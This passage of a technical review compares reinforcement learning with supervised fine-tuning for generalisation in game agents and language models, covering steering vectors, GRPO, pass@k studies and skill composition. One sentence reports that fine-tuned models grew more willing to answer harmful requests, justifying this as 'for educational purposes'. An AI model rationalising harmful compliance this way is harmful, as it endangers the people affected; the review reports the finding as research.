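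To edit each pull separately, Mini and colleagues computed

cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese. The researchers made a similar vector for the corner by comparing mazes whose top right-hand ends were at different heights, and adding it made the mouse more likely to head there. The two edits didn't interfere with each other when combined, which is good evidence that the network handles the attractions to the cheese and the corner at least partly separately.

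However, adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse pursue the cheese more strongly, and subtracting the corner vector did not make it avoid the corner. The vectors therefore do not simply control how strongly the mouse pursues each goal. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, which may be why adding it did nothing when the cheese was already visible.

### Finding what one looks for

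Researchers who search a large network for a plan may find one even if none is there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends repeating each analysis on a copy of the network with random weights, as Jenner and colleagues did with their probe. For probes, this comparison eliminates some false discoveries and greatly reduces many of the remaining effects.

Interventions can also give misleading results. To test whether a network carries out some algorithm, researchers have to translate its activations into the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that a translation that fits always exists if there is no limit on how complicated it can be. In its experiments, complicated translations made networks appear to carry out algorithms for tasks that they couldn't perform. The Sokoban and maze results are much less exposed to this problem,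 because Bush and colleagues used only linear probes and the other two teams edited individual channels directly.

An explanation is also more convincing if it predicts behaviour that nobody has seen yet. Taufeeque and colleagues predicted from their account of how routes grow that the agent would take a longer route if that route had a head start, and it did. A vague claim that the agent "plans" would have suggested that it would take the shorter route.

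The researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and they cannot explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving the agent one square, or slightly changing an obstacle's shape, sometimes makes the agent choose a different plan for no apparent reason.

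## Language models: reinforcement learning compared with imitation

The game-playing agents started with random weights, so all their abilities came from their training and the design of their networks. A language model can do much more before it receives any reward, because its developers have already *pretrained* it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Pretraining teaches it a good deal of arithmetic and spatial language, and how to follow written instructions.

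Pretraining makes the results of further training harder to interpret. If the model then succeeds on an altered task, its success may come from either stage. If it fails, the further training may have taught it something too narrow or damaged an ability it already had. Researchers therefore need to know how well the model did on the altered task before the further training.

### Two kinds of further training

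*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. For a prompt x and an example answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it minimises

loss = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The loss falls as the model gives each token of the example a higher probability. The model writes nothing itself during this training.

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and a program checks them, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution. The model is the policy, the prompt is its observation and the answer is its action. Training maximises

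J = E[r(x, y)] − β × E[log(P(y | x) / P_start(y | x))]

The first term is the average reward. The second penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, and β scales this penalty. Some researchers set β to 0.

A popular version, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and becomes more likely, and each wrong one gets −0.58 and becomes less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

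### Cards and streets

The best-known comparison is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which used a Llama model that accepts text and images. In one task, the model combines the values of four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but the test prompt includes a new rule that they count as 11, 12 and 13. In the other task, the model follows directions through city streets. It trains with compass directions such as "northeast", which the test prompt replaces with relative ones such as "slightly left".

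Chu and colleagues also tested visual changes without changing the rules. They trained on black cards and tested on red ones, and trained on New York and tested on cities around the world. They gave the model some SFT first, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning (RL), with equal computation for each.

| Score on the altered task (percent) | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
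|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| New card values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| New direction words, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| New direction words, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Red cards | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| New cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

RL improved every score and SFT lowered every one, but the size of the effect varied widely. After RL, the model still failed on 85 percent of hands with the new card values. The rows for direction words count single steps. When working from images, the model completed no more than 1 percent of whole routes after either kind of training. The result for new cities is impressive but comes from only 18 routes.

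The largest change in the table is the loss of an ability the model already had. Before the two kinds of training diverged, the model chose the right step 80.8 percent of the time in text with the new direction words, and more SFT reduced this to almost zero.

RL's gains also depended on letting the model try each hand several times, with a message from the checking program after each failure. Chu and colleagues found that RL raised the score on new card values by 5.99 points with ten attempts, but by only 0.48 with one. They then gave SFT examples that included failed attempts and the checker's messages, and its score on the new rule still fell. Later studies dispute their conclusion that the problem lay in SFT itself rather than in its data.

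RL needed the initial SFT. Without it, the model wrote long, rambling responses in which the checker could not find an answer to reward, and every run failed. Too much SFT was also harmful. When Chu and colleagues started RL from a model whose accuracy with the new direction words had already fallen below 1 percent, RL could not restore that accuracy.

### Memorising or ignoring the prompt

Chu and colleagues define memorisation as a model's capacity to produce near-exact copies of training examples, but their tests don't measure copying. A model that counts a king as 10 when the prompt says 13 may be applying a rule that worked for every hand in training, without copying any answer. Its mistake would then be a shortcut rather than memorisation as they define it.

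Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* by repeating the card experiment and adding a text version of Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. A Qwen model trained by SFT to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right" scored 0 when the prompt renamed the moves. When the researchers kept that prompt but had the checker accept only the old names, the model succeeded 93 percent of the time, so it could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the new names.

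The instructions had never changed in training, so the rules "answer *up*" and "answer with whatever word the prompt gives for *up*" led to the same answers. Lin and colleagues made the rules lead to different answers by using random words for the moves in every example. They also tried adding worked reasoning to the example answers.

| Sokoban success (percent) | Familiar puzzles | Moves renamed as letters | Larger board, two boxes |
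|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on bare answers | 98 | 0 | 19 |
| SFT on bare answers, varied prompts | 91 | 92 | 9 |
| SFT on worked reasoning | 100 | 73 | 28 |
| SFT on worked reasoning, varied prompts | 100 | 97 | 40 |
| RL after brief SFT | 90 | 76 | 10 |

Varied prompts solved the problem of renamed moves but did not help with harder puzzles. Worked reasoning helped with the harder puzzles. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with both varied prompts and worked reasoning matched or beat RL on every test in both games, except that a Llama model scored 37 percent with RL and 23 percent with SFT on five-card hands.

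This shows that imitation doesn't have to produce the shortcut, but it is weaker evidence that SFT is the better method. The worked reasoning came from a model that Lin and colleagues had trained by RL on the same tasks, so SFT was imitating what RL had produced. Some of their RL runs also did poorly, with the Llama model solving only 43 percent of familiar puzzles. And they chose the best version of each model by its average score on these same tests, which probably inflates all the results somewhat.

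### Staying close to the starting model

If the instructions never change in training, a model that ignores them earns as much reward as one that uses them. Something other than the reward must therefore have kept the RL-trained model from learning to ignore them. One possible explanation is that RL changes a model less than imitation does, so a model that already uses its instructions keeps using them.

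Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured this change by the *KL divergence*. If p(y) is the probability of answer y under the starting model and q(y) is its probability after training, then

D(q‖p) = Σ q(y) × log(q(y) / p(y))

They illustrate the idea with a network that sees a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the picture shows a 4 and the starting network answers "4" with probability 0.4, "8" with probability 0.2, and an odd digit otherwise. Keeping only the correct answers and rescaling their probabilities gives a network that answers "4" two-thirds of the time and "8" one-third, a divergence of log(1/0.6) = 0.51 from the starting network. SFT on examples always labeled "8" would also make every answer correct, but with a divergence of log(1/0.2) = 1.61.

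Shenfeld and colleagues prove that filtering a model's own answers in this way gives the always-correct distribution closest to the model's original one. Under further conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the closest such policy that the model can represent.

In their experiments on maths, science questions and the use of software tools, RL taught a small language model the new task with almost no loss on unrelated benchmarks. SFT reached similar scores on the new task only with much larger losses on those benchmarks. Divergence, measured in the opposite direction from the formula above, accounted for 71 percent of the variation in forgetting. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes a figure of 96 percent, which comes from the digit task.

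Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own answers and learns from wrong ones as well as right ones. To find out which difference reduces forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on only its own correct answers, and it forgot about as little as with full RL. A model trained on right and wrong answers written by others forgot about as much as with SFT. In the digit task, SFT on labels chosen to keep the network close to its starting point caused even less forgetting than RL, so the benefit doesn't depend on reward itself.

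These experiments measure how well a model keeps its old abilities, not how well it handles an altered version of the new task. Their results are consistent with the collapse on direction words, where the model had an existing ability to lose. They do less to explain why RL raised the score in new cities from 16.7 to 77.8 percent, since staying close to the starting point would not by itself produce such a large improvement.

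### Examples that are too hard

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, point instead to the difficulty of the examples. With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a prompt if all its sampled answers are wrong, whereas SFT trains it to imitate the right answer. Lu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each training prompt and sorted the prompts into easy (all right), medium (mixed) and hard (all wrong). They then used SFT to train a vision-language model on equal amounts of each.

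| Accuracy at naming objects (percent) | Ordinary photos | Artistic renditions | Unusually difficult photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.3 | 57.3 | 41.1 |
| SFT on easy examples | 79.2 | 59.4 | 42.2 |
| SFT on medium examples | 85.5 | 58.7 | 42.5 |
| SFT on hard examples | 85.3 | 43.3 | 34.9 |

Training on medium or hard examples made the model about equally good at naming objects in ordinary photos, but training on the hard ones lowered its score on artistic renditions by 14 points. When the researchers removed the hard examples, SFT averaged 61.1 percent over four altered tests, compared with 59.5 for RL and 57.6 for ordinary SFT. (The paper prints 62.1, but the four scores it lists average 61.1.) In most of these experiments, the researchers trained only a small set of added weights. But when they trained all the weights of a smaller model, RL scored 50.6 percent on artistic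 renditions, compared with 45.0 for SFT on medium examples.

This explanation overlaps with the one about staying close to the starting point. A hard example is one whose answer the model hardly ever gives, so learning to imitate that answer requires a large change. Lu and colleagues found that hard examples produced much larger adjustments to the network. Removing hard examples may work because it keeps the model near its starting point.

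### Giving imitation more to work with

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that many comparisons give SFT too little data. In their RL runs, the model wrote eight answers to every maths problem, while a typical SFT dataset has one correct answer for each. They trained a Qwen model by SFT on about 39,000 correct answers, as many as RL had used, and it scored almost as well as the RL-trained model on twelve tests outside maths. It matched the RL-trained model when they added about 98,000 incorrect answers, which brought the total up to the number used in RL. The incorrect answers may have helped because many of their steps were sound.

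The best mixture did better than RL, but 90 percent of it came from a model already trained by RL. As with the Sokoban puzzles, matching RL with SFT this way required running RL first.

Some of the measured transfer may also come from better formatting of answers. RL on maths raised the average on the twelve other tests from 33.8 to 43.8. On one of them, MMLU-Pro, the starting model scored 9.2, the RL model 45.7 and one of the SFT models 1.1. The questions have up to ten options, so guessing should give about 10 percent. A score of 1.1 suggests that the model often failed to put its answer in the form the marking program expected. MMLU-Pro accounts for about 3 of the 10 points that RL gained.

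SFT can also look worse than it is if researchers stop training early. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained a larger Qwen model on 20,480 maths problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, the model had improved at maths but gained little elsewhere, and it had got worse on some tests. After eight passes, its score on graduate-level science questions had risen from 44.1 to 63.3 percent.

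The content of the examples seems to matter less than the reasoning in them. When Ren and colleagues used worked solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic game much like the one with the cards, the science score still rose to 53.0. Lower-quality solutions to a wide range of maths problems reduced it to 38.4. Weaker models gained little from the long solutions and tended to copy their length. The strong models also became more willing to answer harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the answer was "for educational purposes". These comparisons are with the starting model, not with RL, so they show that imitation can transfer but not that it transfers as well as RL.

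### When reward training does not transfer

*Breaking Barriers* (2025) reports that 100 steps of RL on maths raised accuracy by 1.74 points on maths and lowered it by 0.31 points in other domains. The gap widened as training went on. Hou and colleagues, by contrast, found a gain of 10 points. A starting model that already puts its answers in the expected form has less to gain from RL, which may explain part of the difference.

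RLVR can also reward bad reasoning, because it usually checks only the final answer. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) examines problems that models fail to learn even though they sometimes answer them correctly. The reasoning behind those correct answers was often flawed, and training did not improve it. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RLVR changed a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. This is relevant to whether reward can add skills that the starting model lacked.

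### A guarantee about unseen prompts

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove a lower limit on how well a trained model will do on new prompts. Suppose there are m training prompts, the model answers each one n times, and every answer scores 0 or 1. Let C be the number of bits needed to write down the change that training made to the model. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

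average on new prompts ≥ average on training prompts − (1 + 1/√n) × √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

C bits can describe only a limited number of different changes. If C is small compared with m, none of those changes is likely to fit so many prompts by luck.

Ordinary RL changes far too many parameters for this to work. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a teacher by RL, then trained a student to match the teacher's token probabilities on answers the student had written. The student had only 3,984 trainable parameters, each rounded to one of five values. For maths, C was 7,726 bits, m was 456,285 and n was 64. With δ at 0.05, the last term is 0.086. Estimating the training average from a sample of 4,096 prompts adds 0.022, so the guaranteed accuracy is about 11 points below the measured accuracy.

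On average, the teachers' changes took 14,796 times as many bits as the students'. With a C that large, the last term would be more than 10, too large to guarantee anything about accuracy, which can't exceed 1. The guarantee therefore applies to the compressed student but not to the model that RL produced directly, although the students kept 84 to 97 percent of their teachers' accuracy.

Across maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points higher than the starting model's. The students can't have achieved this by memorising their training prompts. But the guarantee applies only to new prompts from the same source, so a shortcut that works throughout that source would be enough to meet it.

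Zhu and colleagues extend the result to prompts from a different source, on the assumption that someone has a sample of those prompts and a checker that works on them, and chose the model without using the sample. C then drops out. If m and n now describe the new sample,

average on shifted prompts ≥ average on the sample − (1 + 1/√n) × √[ln(2/δ) / 2m]

With 4,096 prompts and 64 answers to each, the last term is 0.024. This is a margin of error for a test already run on the new prompts, so it can't predict from training alone whether a model will cope with a change.

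Zhu and colleagues used it to test each student on the three domains that student had not trained on. The guaranteed accuracy was higher than the starting model's accuracy in nine of the twelve cases. Training on maths transferred best, raising guaranteed accuracy on general knowledge to 25.9 points above the starting model's accuracy. Training on database queries left guaranteed accuracy on maths 4.0 points below the starting model's, though the margin of error could account for more than half of that shortfall.

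## Language models: new skills or better use of old ones

A language model that scores higher after reinforcement learning may have learned to do something new, or it may have become more likely to give right answers that it could already produce occasionally. Researchers usually try to tell these apart by giving the model as it was before reinforcement learning many attempts at each problem.

### Counting attempts

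*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the pass@k of a whole test is the average over its problems.

Suppose a test has 50 easier problems and 50 harder ones. Before training, a model solves the easier ones on 40 percent of attempts and the harder ones on 3 percent. After training, the figures are 90 percent and 0.1 percent.

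| Attempts allowed | Pass@k before training (percent) | Pass@k after training (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.5 | 45.1 |
| 10 | 62.8 | 50.5 |
| 100 | 97.6 | 54.8 |

Training has more than doubled the chance that the model's first answer is correct. But with 100 attempts at each, the original model solves nearly every problem, while the trained model solves just over half.

GRPO could produce this pattern. If a model answers a problem correctly 3 percent of the time and GRPO samples eight answers, all eight are wrong 78 percent of the time, and the model then learns nothing from that problem. It therefore learns mostly from easier problems, and the style of answer that suits them may replace the style that harder problems need.

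### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained by RLVR with their base models on maths, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another run, RLVR raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR selects answers the base model could already produce.

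A model with hundreds of attempts can also be right by luck. But when the reasoning behind correct answers was read for the school maths problems that each model solved least often, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. Base models also caught up in programming, where a lucky guess will hardly ever pass every test.

They also found that the base model was quite likely to give the trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two problems.

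*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 school maths problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL when always choosing the most likely next token, but got right afterwards. With 64 random samples per problem, the base model solved all 29, and its average success rate on a single sample was 23.5 percent. Short training mostly taught the model to format its answers as expected. Another 2,000 steps modestly improved its reasoning, raising accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 percent when the marking ignored format.

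The argument for selection needs a limit on the number of attempts. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with enough attempts it would produce any answer, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. If training raises a model's success rate from one in a million attempts to nine in ten, we could still call that selection, but the base model would have been no use for finding the answer.

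### Problems the base model never solves

Other researchers have looked for problems that the base model can't solve in any practical number of attempts. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *RL Grokking Recipe* that ProRL, a project that trained a model for an unusually long time, found gains beyond the base model on puzzles that arrange letters in two dimensions. But they argue that large, mixed training sets make it hard to tell why a model improved.

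One test uses Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured marks on a tape. The researchers turned the game into a small programming language with new syntax and wrote their own puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions. In one family of puzzles, the factory has to accept every tape that contains a given sequence of colours.

A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, so its average success rate was very probably below 0.03 percent. Ordinary RL failed because there were no correct solutions to reward. Sun and colleagues therefore first gave partial credit for each test case that a program handled correctly. When they switched to rewarding only complete solutions, the model succeeded less than 1 percent of the time for about 450 steps, then suddenly improved and eventually solved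 every test puzzle.

This is hard to describe usefully as selection, because the model learned a method that worked on colour sequences it had not trained on. But the reward alone was not enough to teach it the method. The experimenters first had to design a series of easier tasks at which it could succeed.

The same project tested transfer with programs that simulate bouncing balls. Models did fairly well on harder versions and new combinations of familiar features, but poorly on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as recognising that a ball's path would repeat forever. *OMEGA* (2025), which tests models on families of maths problems, likewise found that accuracy after RL was near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

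### Random rewards and familiar test questions

A model's test score can rise even when the reward teaches it nothing. Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math models improved substantially on a standard maths test when the rewards were random, and even when training rewarded wrong answers. Llama models gained much less or got worse. Random rewards contain no information about maths, so the improvement must have come from abilities the Qwen models already had. Shao and colleagues attributed much of it to a detail of the training algorithm that strengthens a model's existing tendencies, which in Qwen included reasoning by writing out computer code.

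The models may also have seen the test questions during training. In another 2025 study, Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models only the first part of questions from a popular maths benchmark. The models could often complete the question and answer it, which they couldn't do with questions published later. On newly generated arithmetic problems, training with correct rewards reliably improved the models' performance, but training with random rewards did not.

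These findings weaken the evidence both for and against new skills. Some apparent gains in reasoning may be better recall. But a base model that has seen the answers will also do very well in 1,000 attempts, which makes it look as if RL adds no new skills. The result on 29 school maths problems is open to this doubt, because it comes from a Qwen maths model and a widely used benchmark.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, suspect that base models catch up with RL-trained ones partly because RL gives a model little incentive to learn a new way of solving training problems it can already solve.

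### Teaching a model to combine functions

Yuan and colleagues invented a task that no model could have been trained on. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". For example, one function puts brackets round each letter, and another removes repeated neighbours. Removing the repeats from "aab" and then adding the brackets gives "«a»«b»".

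A Llama model first learned all 25 functions by imitating correct worked answers, until it could apply each one from its name alone. Yuan and colleagues then used RL to train it on pairs, with one function nested inside another. They used only some of the functions in these pairs and kept the others for testing. The model had therefore learned every function in the test but had never practised combining them.

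| Training in the second stage | Two nested functions (percent correct) | Three nested functions (percent correct) |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | under 25 | near 0 |
| Imitating its own correct answers on pairs | 15 | at most 2.6 |
| RL on pairs | 64 | 27 |

The gains from RL on pairs of nested functions carried over to new functions and deeper nesting, and accuracy on four nested functions rose from 1 percent to about 15 percent. The model's errors on three nested functions also changed. Before RL on pairs, most came from ignoring or misreading the nesting. Afterward, the model never ignored the nesting, and most errors came from applying a single function wrongly.

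The skill was still far from reliable. If a model got each function right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, it would get three in a row right 73 percent of the time, well above 27 percent.

In the same experiment, the pass@k results differed between easy and hard problems. With one or two functions, the base model caught up as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had found elsewhere. With five functions, the trained model's lead widened from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems could obscure this widening lead on the hard ones.

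The skill of combining functions also helped in another task, Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17 percent of problems with three numbers. RL on single string functions raised this to about 20 percent, and RL that included nested pairs raised it to 35 percent, although neither model had practised Countdown with RL. A model that knew how to combine functions but had not learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

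### When practice on the parts is enough

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that it describes as in tension with this one. Its problems chain together several small calculations. Although the model could do each calculation separately, RL on chains of three to five calculations helped only if the model had earlier imitated some two-calculation examples.

The difficulty of the first training problems may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues started RL with pairs, which their model could sometimes solve. A model that has never combined anything will rarely complete a chain of three to five parts, so it may get too few rewards to learn from.

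The experiments agree more closely that a model that practises only separate skills usually fails to combine them. In *OMEGA*, models often scored above 69 percent on each of two maths skills after RL but usually failed when a problem needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds the same failure, and also finds that practice on combined tasks improves the single skills. This is what we would expect if RL teaches only what a model needs to earn reward, because a model practising single skills can earn full reward without learning to pass one result on to the next step.

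Models trained to combine skills can often handle longer combinations than those they trained on. *Composition-RL* (2026) used RL to train models on pairs of maths problems in which the second needed the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion parameters then scored 69.4 percent, compared with 40.3 percent after RL on ordinary problems. A model with 30 billion parameters scored 78.4 percent, compared with 58.5 percent after RL on ordinary problems.

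Some combinations remain harder than others of the same depth. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tracked the shape of the expressions that a model wrote in Countdown. What the model learned through RL carried over to more numbers and to shapes it had not practised, but it still struggled with expressions that nest to the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)). If it had learned one fully general way to combine steps, the side the brackets fall on should matter less.

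### Checking every step

The Llama model that learned the string functions had already been pretrained on an enormous amount of text, so RL may have strengthened a way of combining steps that the model had learned from that text. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) raise this objection in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* and avoid it by pretraining a small model on an invented language.

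In this language, rules such as ae → c and bc → a replace a group of letters with a single letter. The model was pretrained on chains of single steps, some of which applied the rules in reverse. RL then rewarded it for reducing a long word to the right final letter in at most 256 tokens. The harder problems could not be solved one step at a time within that limit, so the model needed shortcuts. A valid shortcut combines real rules. For example, bae → a combines the two rules above. But the reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so a solution that used a false rule received the same reward if it happened to end on the right letter.

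On the two hardest groups of problems, the pretrained model had no successes in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It first got better at single steps, then began combining them into valid shortcuts and reused them on later problems. A second model, trained to imitate its own successful answers, also found some valid shortcuts but used many more false ones.

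GRPO's comparison of right and wrong answers helps to explain the difference. Take the earlier case of two right answers out of eight, with advantages of 1.73 for right answers and −0.58 for wrong ones. If a false rule appears in one right answer and five wrong ones, the total push on it is

1.73 − 5 × 0.58 ≈ −1.2

and the model becomes less likely to use it. A model that only imitates right answers copies the false rule from the one success and never learns about the five failures. The protection depends on false rules usually leading to failure. RL would reinforce a false rule that reliably ended on the right letter.

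The length limit accounts for part of the gap between the two models. The pretrained model already knew the single steps, and with a higher limit it might have solved some of these problems the long way. RL added a shorter procedure built from those steps. But RL did not reliably produce such shortcuts when the pretraining data had presented reductions mostly one at a time rather than in sustained runs.

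Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with a pretrained Qwen model that had to simplify logical circuits. In four groups of 40 problems too long to solve using only single steps, the RL-trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 within 16 attempts. The original model rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts. Every success used at least one valid shortcut. The trained model also simplified "X or (exactly one of Y and Y)" to X in 7 of 9 circuits, although training had never required this shortcut. It had apparently learned something about expressions that cancel out, not only the cases that earned reward.

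### Questions about cause and effect

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, asked whether RLVR on one kind of causal question helps with others. They used *association* questions, about what seeing one thing implies about another, *intervention* questions, about what happens if someone changes something, and *counterfactual* questions, about what would have happened if one thing had been different. For example, suppose the lamp was on and the left lever was live in one of the training lever rooms. A counterfactual question is whether the lever would still have been live if someone had switched the lamp off. It would, because the lamp doesn't affect the levers.

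Lu and colleagues trained Qwen models of three sizes on one of three kinds of question, then tested them on all three kinds. Each problem described ten yes-or-no variables, which ones affected which, and all the probabilities. Most of the reward depended on giving the answer correctly to within 0.01. For comparison, they also tested models trained to imitate answers without any reasoning.

For models with 7 or 32 billion parameters, RLVR transferred better than imitation to kinds of question not used in training. It also did better on the kind used in training, except for counterfactuals, where imitation did better at every model size. The larger models came to sum over the unknown variables one at a time, a procedure that all three kinds of question share. They also confused interventions with observations less often.

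Models with 3 billion parameters gained little from RLVR. Before training, they attempted step-by-step reasoning but rarely succeeded, and afterwards they gave only an answer. Training can favour guessing when a model's reasoning almost never earns reward.

RLVR here seems to have refined a procedure that the larger models could already partly carry out. Much of its advantage over imitation probably came from reasoning before answering, since the largest model did better when it reasoned without further training than when it was trained to give only the answer. Every problem supplied the causal diagram, so the experiment shows that a language model can get better at calculating with a given causal model, but not that it can get better at working out what causes what.

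### Maths from conversation

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared training on maths with training on open-ended conversation. For conversation, where no program can check the answer, the study used a *reward model*, a separate network trained on people's preferences to score whole responses. Each run used 5,000 prompts and the same Qwen base model.

| Score (percent) | Base model | RL on maths, answers checked | RL on conversation, reward model |
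|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

The model trained on conversation never had an answer checked against a solution, yet it improved at maths almost as much as the one trained on maths. Training on maths also helped with conversation, but only about half as much.

Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may itself favour correct reasoning. It is also possible that many kinds of training can draw out the base model's existing maths ability, in which case similar gains from two very different rewards would be a sign of selection of existing skills. Better formatting doesn't explain the gain, because reasoning errors on the maths test fell from 26.6 to about 20 percent. The trained models also stayed ahead of the base model on competition problems at every number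 of attempts up to 32. But Yue and colleagues often saw base models catch up only after more than 32 attempts, so this comparison can't rule out selection.

### Building new tasks from old ones

If practice at combining steps helps, designers can produce more of it by joining existing tasks. Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* with a method called RACES. They started with 300 small tasks that a program can check, and joined two whenever the output of one was the right type of input for the other. In some of the resulting problems, the model must give every intermediate result. In others, it is given the start and end of a chain and must work out the order of the steps, sometimes with irrelevant steps mixed in.

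They then tested two models on six benchmarks covering programming, logic, maths, long documents and instruction following, none of which they had used to build the tasks.

| Average score | Before RL | RL on separate tasks | RL on joined tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 48.2 | 48.8 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.8 | 60.1 | 61.1 |

Joining tasks drawn from a pool of only 50 gave results comparable to training on all 300 separately, so combination can partly replace variety.

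The gains are small, and joining the tasks changed more than one aspect of training. Both kinds of training used 12,800 problems, but each joined problem contained 2 to 6 tasks if the model had to work out the order of the steps, and 2 to 12 otherwise. The model trained on joined problems therefore worked on several times as many tasks in total. Some joined problems also gave partial credit, which provides more information than marking an answer right or wrong. A comparison that matched the number of component tasks would show more clearly how much joining them contributed.

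### Making each step familiar

A model can also handle an unfamiliar task if something else breaks the task into familiar pieces. Language models usually work inside a *harness*, a program that selects the model's input text and carries out its commands. Many harnesses give the model the full history of the task before each move, so a task longer than those in training produces a kind of input the model was never trained on.

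Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained models in a harness called a Recursive Language Model (RLM), which keeps a long document outside the main model's context window. The main model writes code that cuts the document up and calls fresh copies of a language model on the pieces. A document eight times as long then needs about eight times as many calls, and each call is much like those in training.

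After RL on short tasks only, the RLM's performance carried over to versions 2 to 64 times longer. It also carried over to new subjects that suited the same plan, such as from sorting general questions into categories to picking out spam. Without a harness, the model often earned more reward than the RLM on the short training tasks but improved much less on the long ones. As with the CartPole agents, choosing by training reward would often have meant picking the system that generalised worse.

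The main model learned a plan that transferred, but much of the result was due to the harness. Its designers chose to show the model the document in pieces, much as the designers of some Atari agents chose to make only relative positions matter. The model learned a new way to organise the task, but the copies that read the pieces relied on abilities it already had.

RL in the same harness did not always teach models a plan that was useful for other tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained models on short tasks and tested them on eight harder benchmarks that needed different plans. The average score rose by 7.0 points for a weaker Qwen model and by 2.4 for a stronger one. After training, the weaker model handed work to copies of itself in 36 percent of runs, down from 50 percent, because writing code was enough for many of the training tasks.

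The researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5 design artificial practice tasks, each meant to require a plan suited to one of the benchmarks. In some tasks, fake helpers returned the right answer for each piece, so the main model practised only the planning. RL on the artificial tasks raised the stronger model's average from 46.1 to 52.9, and imitation of worked examples raised it to 58.5. The practice documents shared no text with the test, but Claude had seen other examples from each benchmark. The result shows that a plan can transfer to new material, but it is weaker evidence that a model can find the right plan for a kind of task nobody prepared it for.

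Even the model with the best average had trouble when Zhang and colleagues combined four tasks in sequence, though it could nearly always solve each one individually. In one long session, it completed all four in 55.2 percent of cases. A hint to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself after each success lowered this to 47.2 percent. After the model had practised these handoffs on artificial examples, the rate rose to 77.5 percent.

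## Frontier systems on unfamiliar tasks

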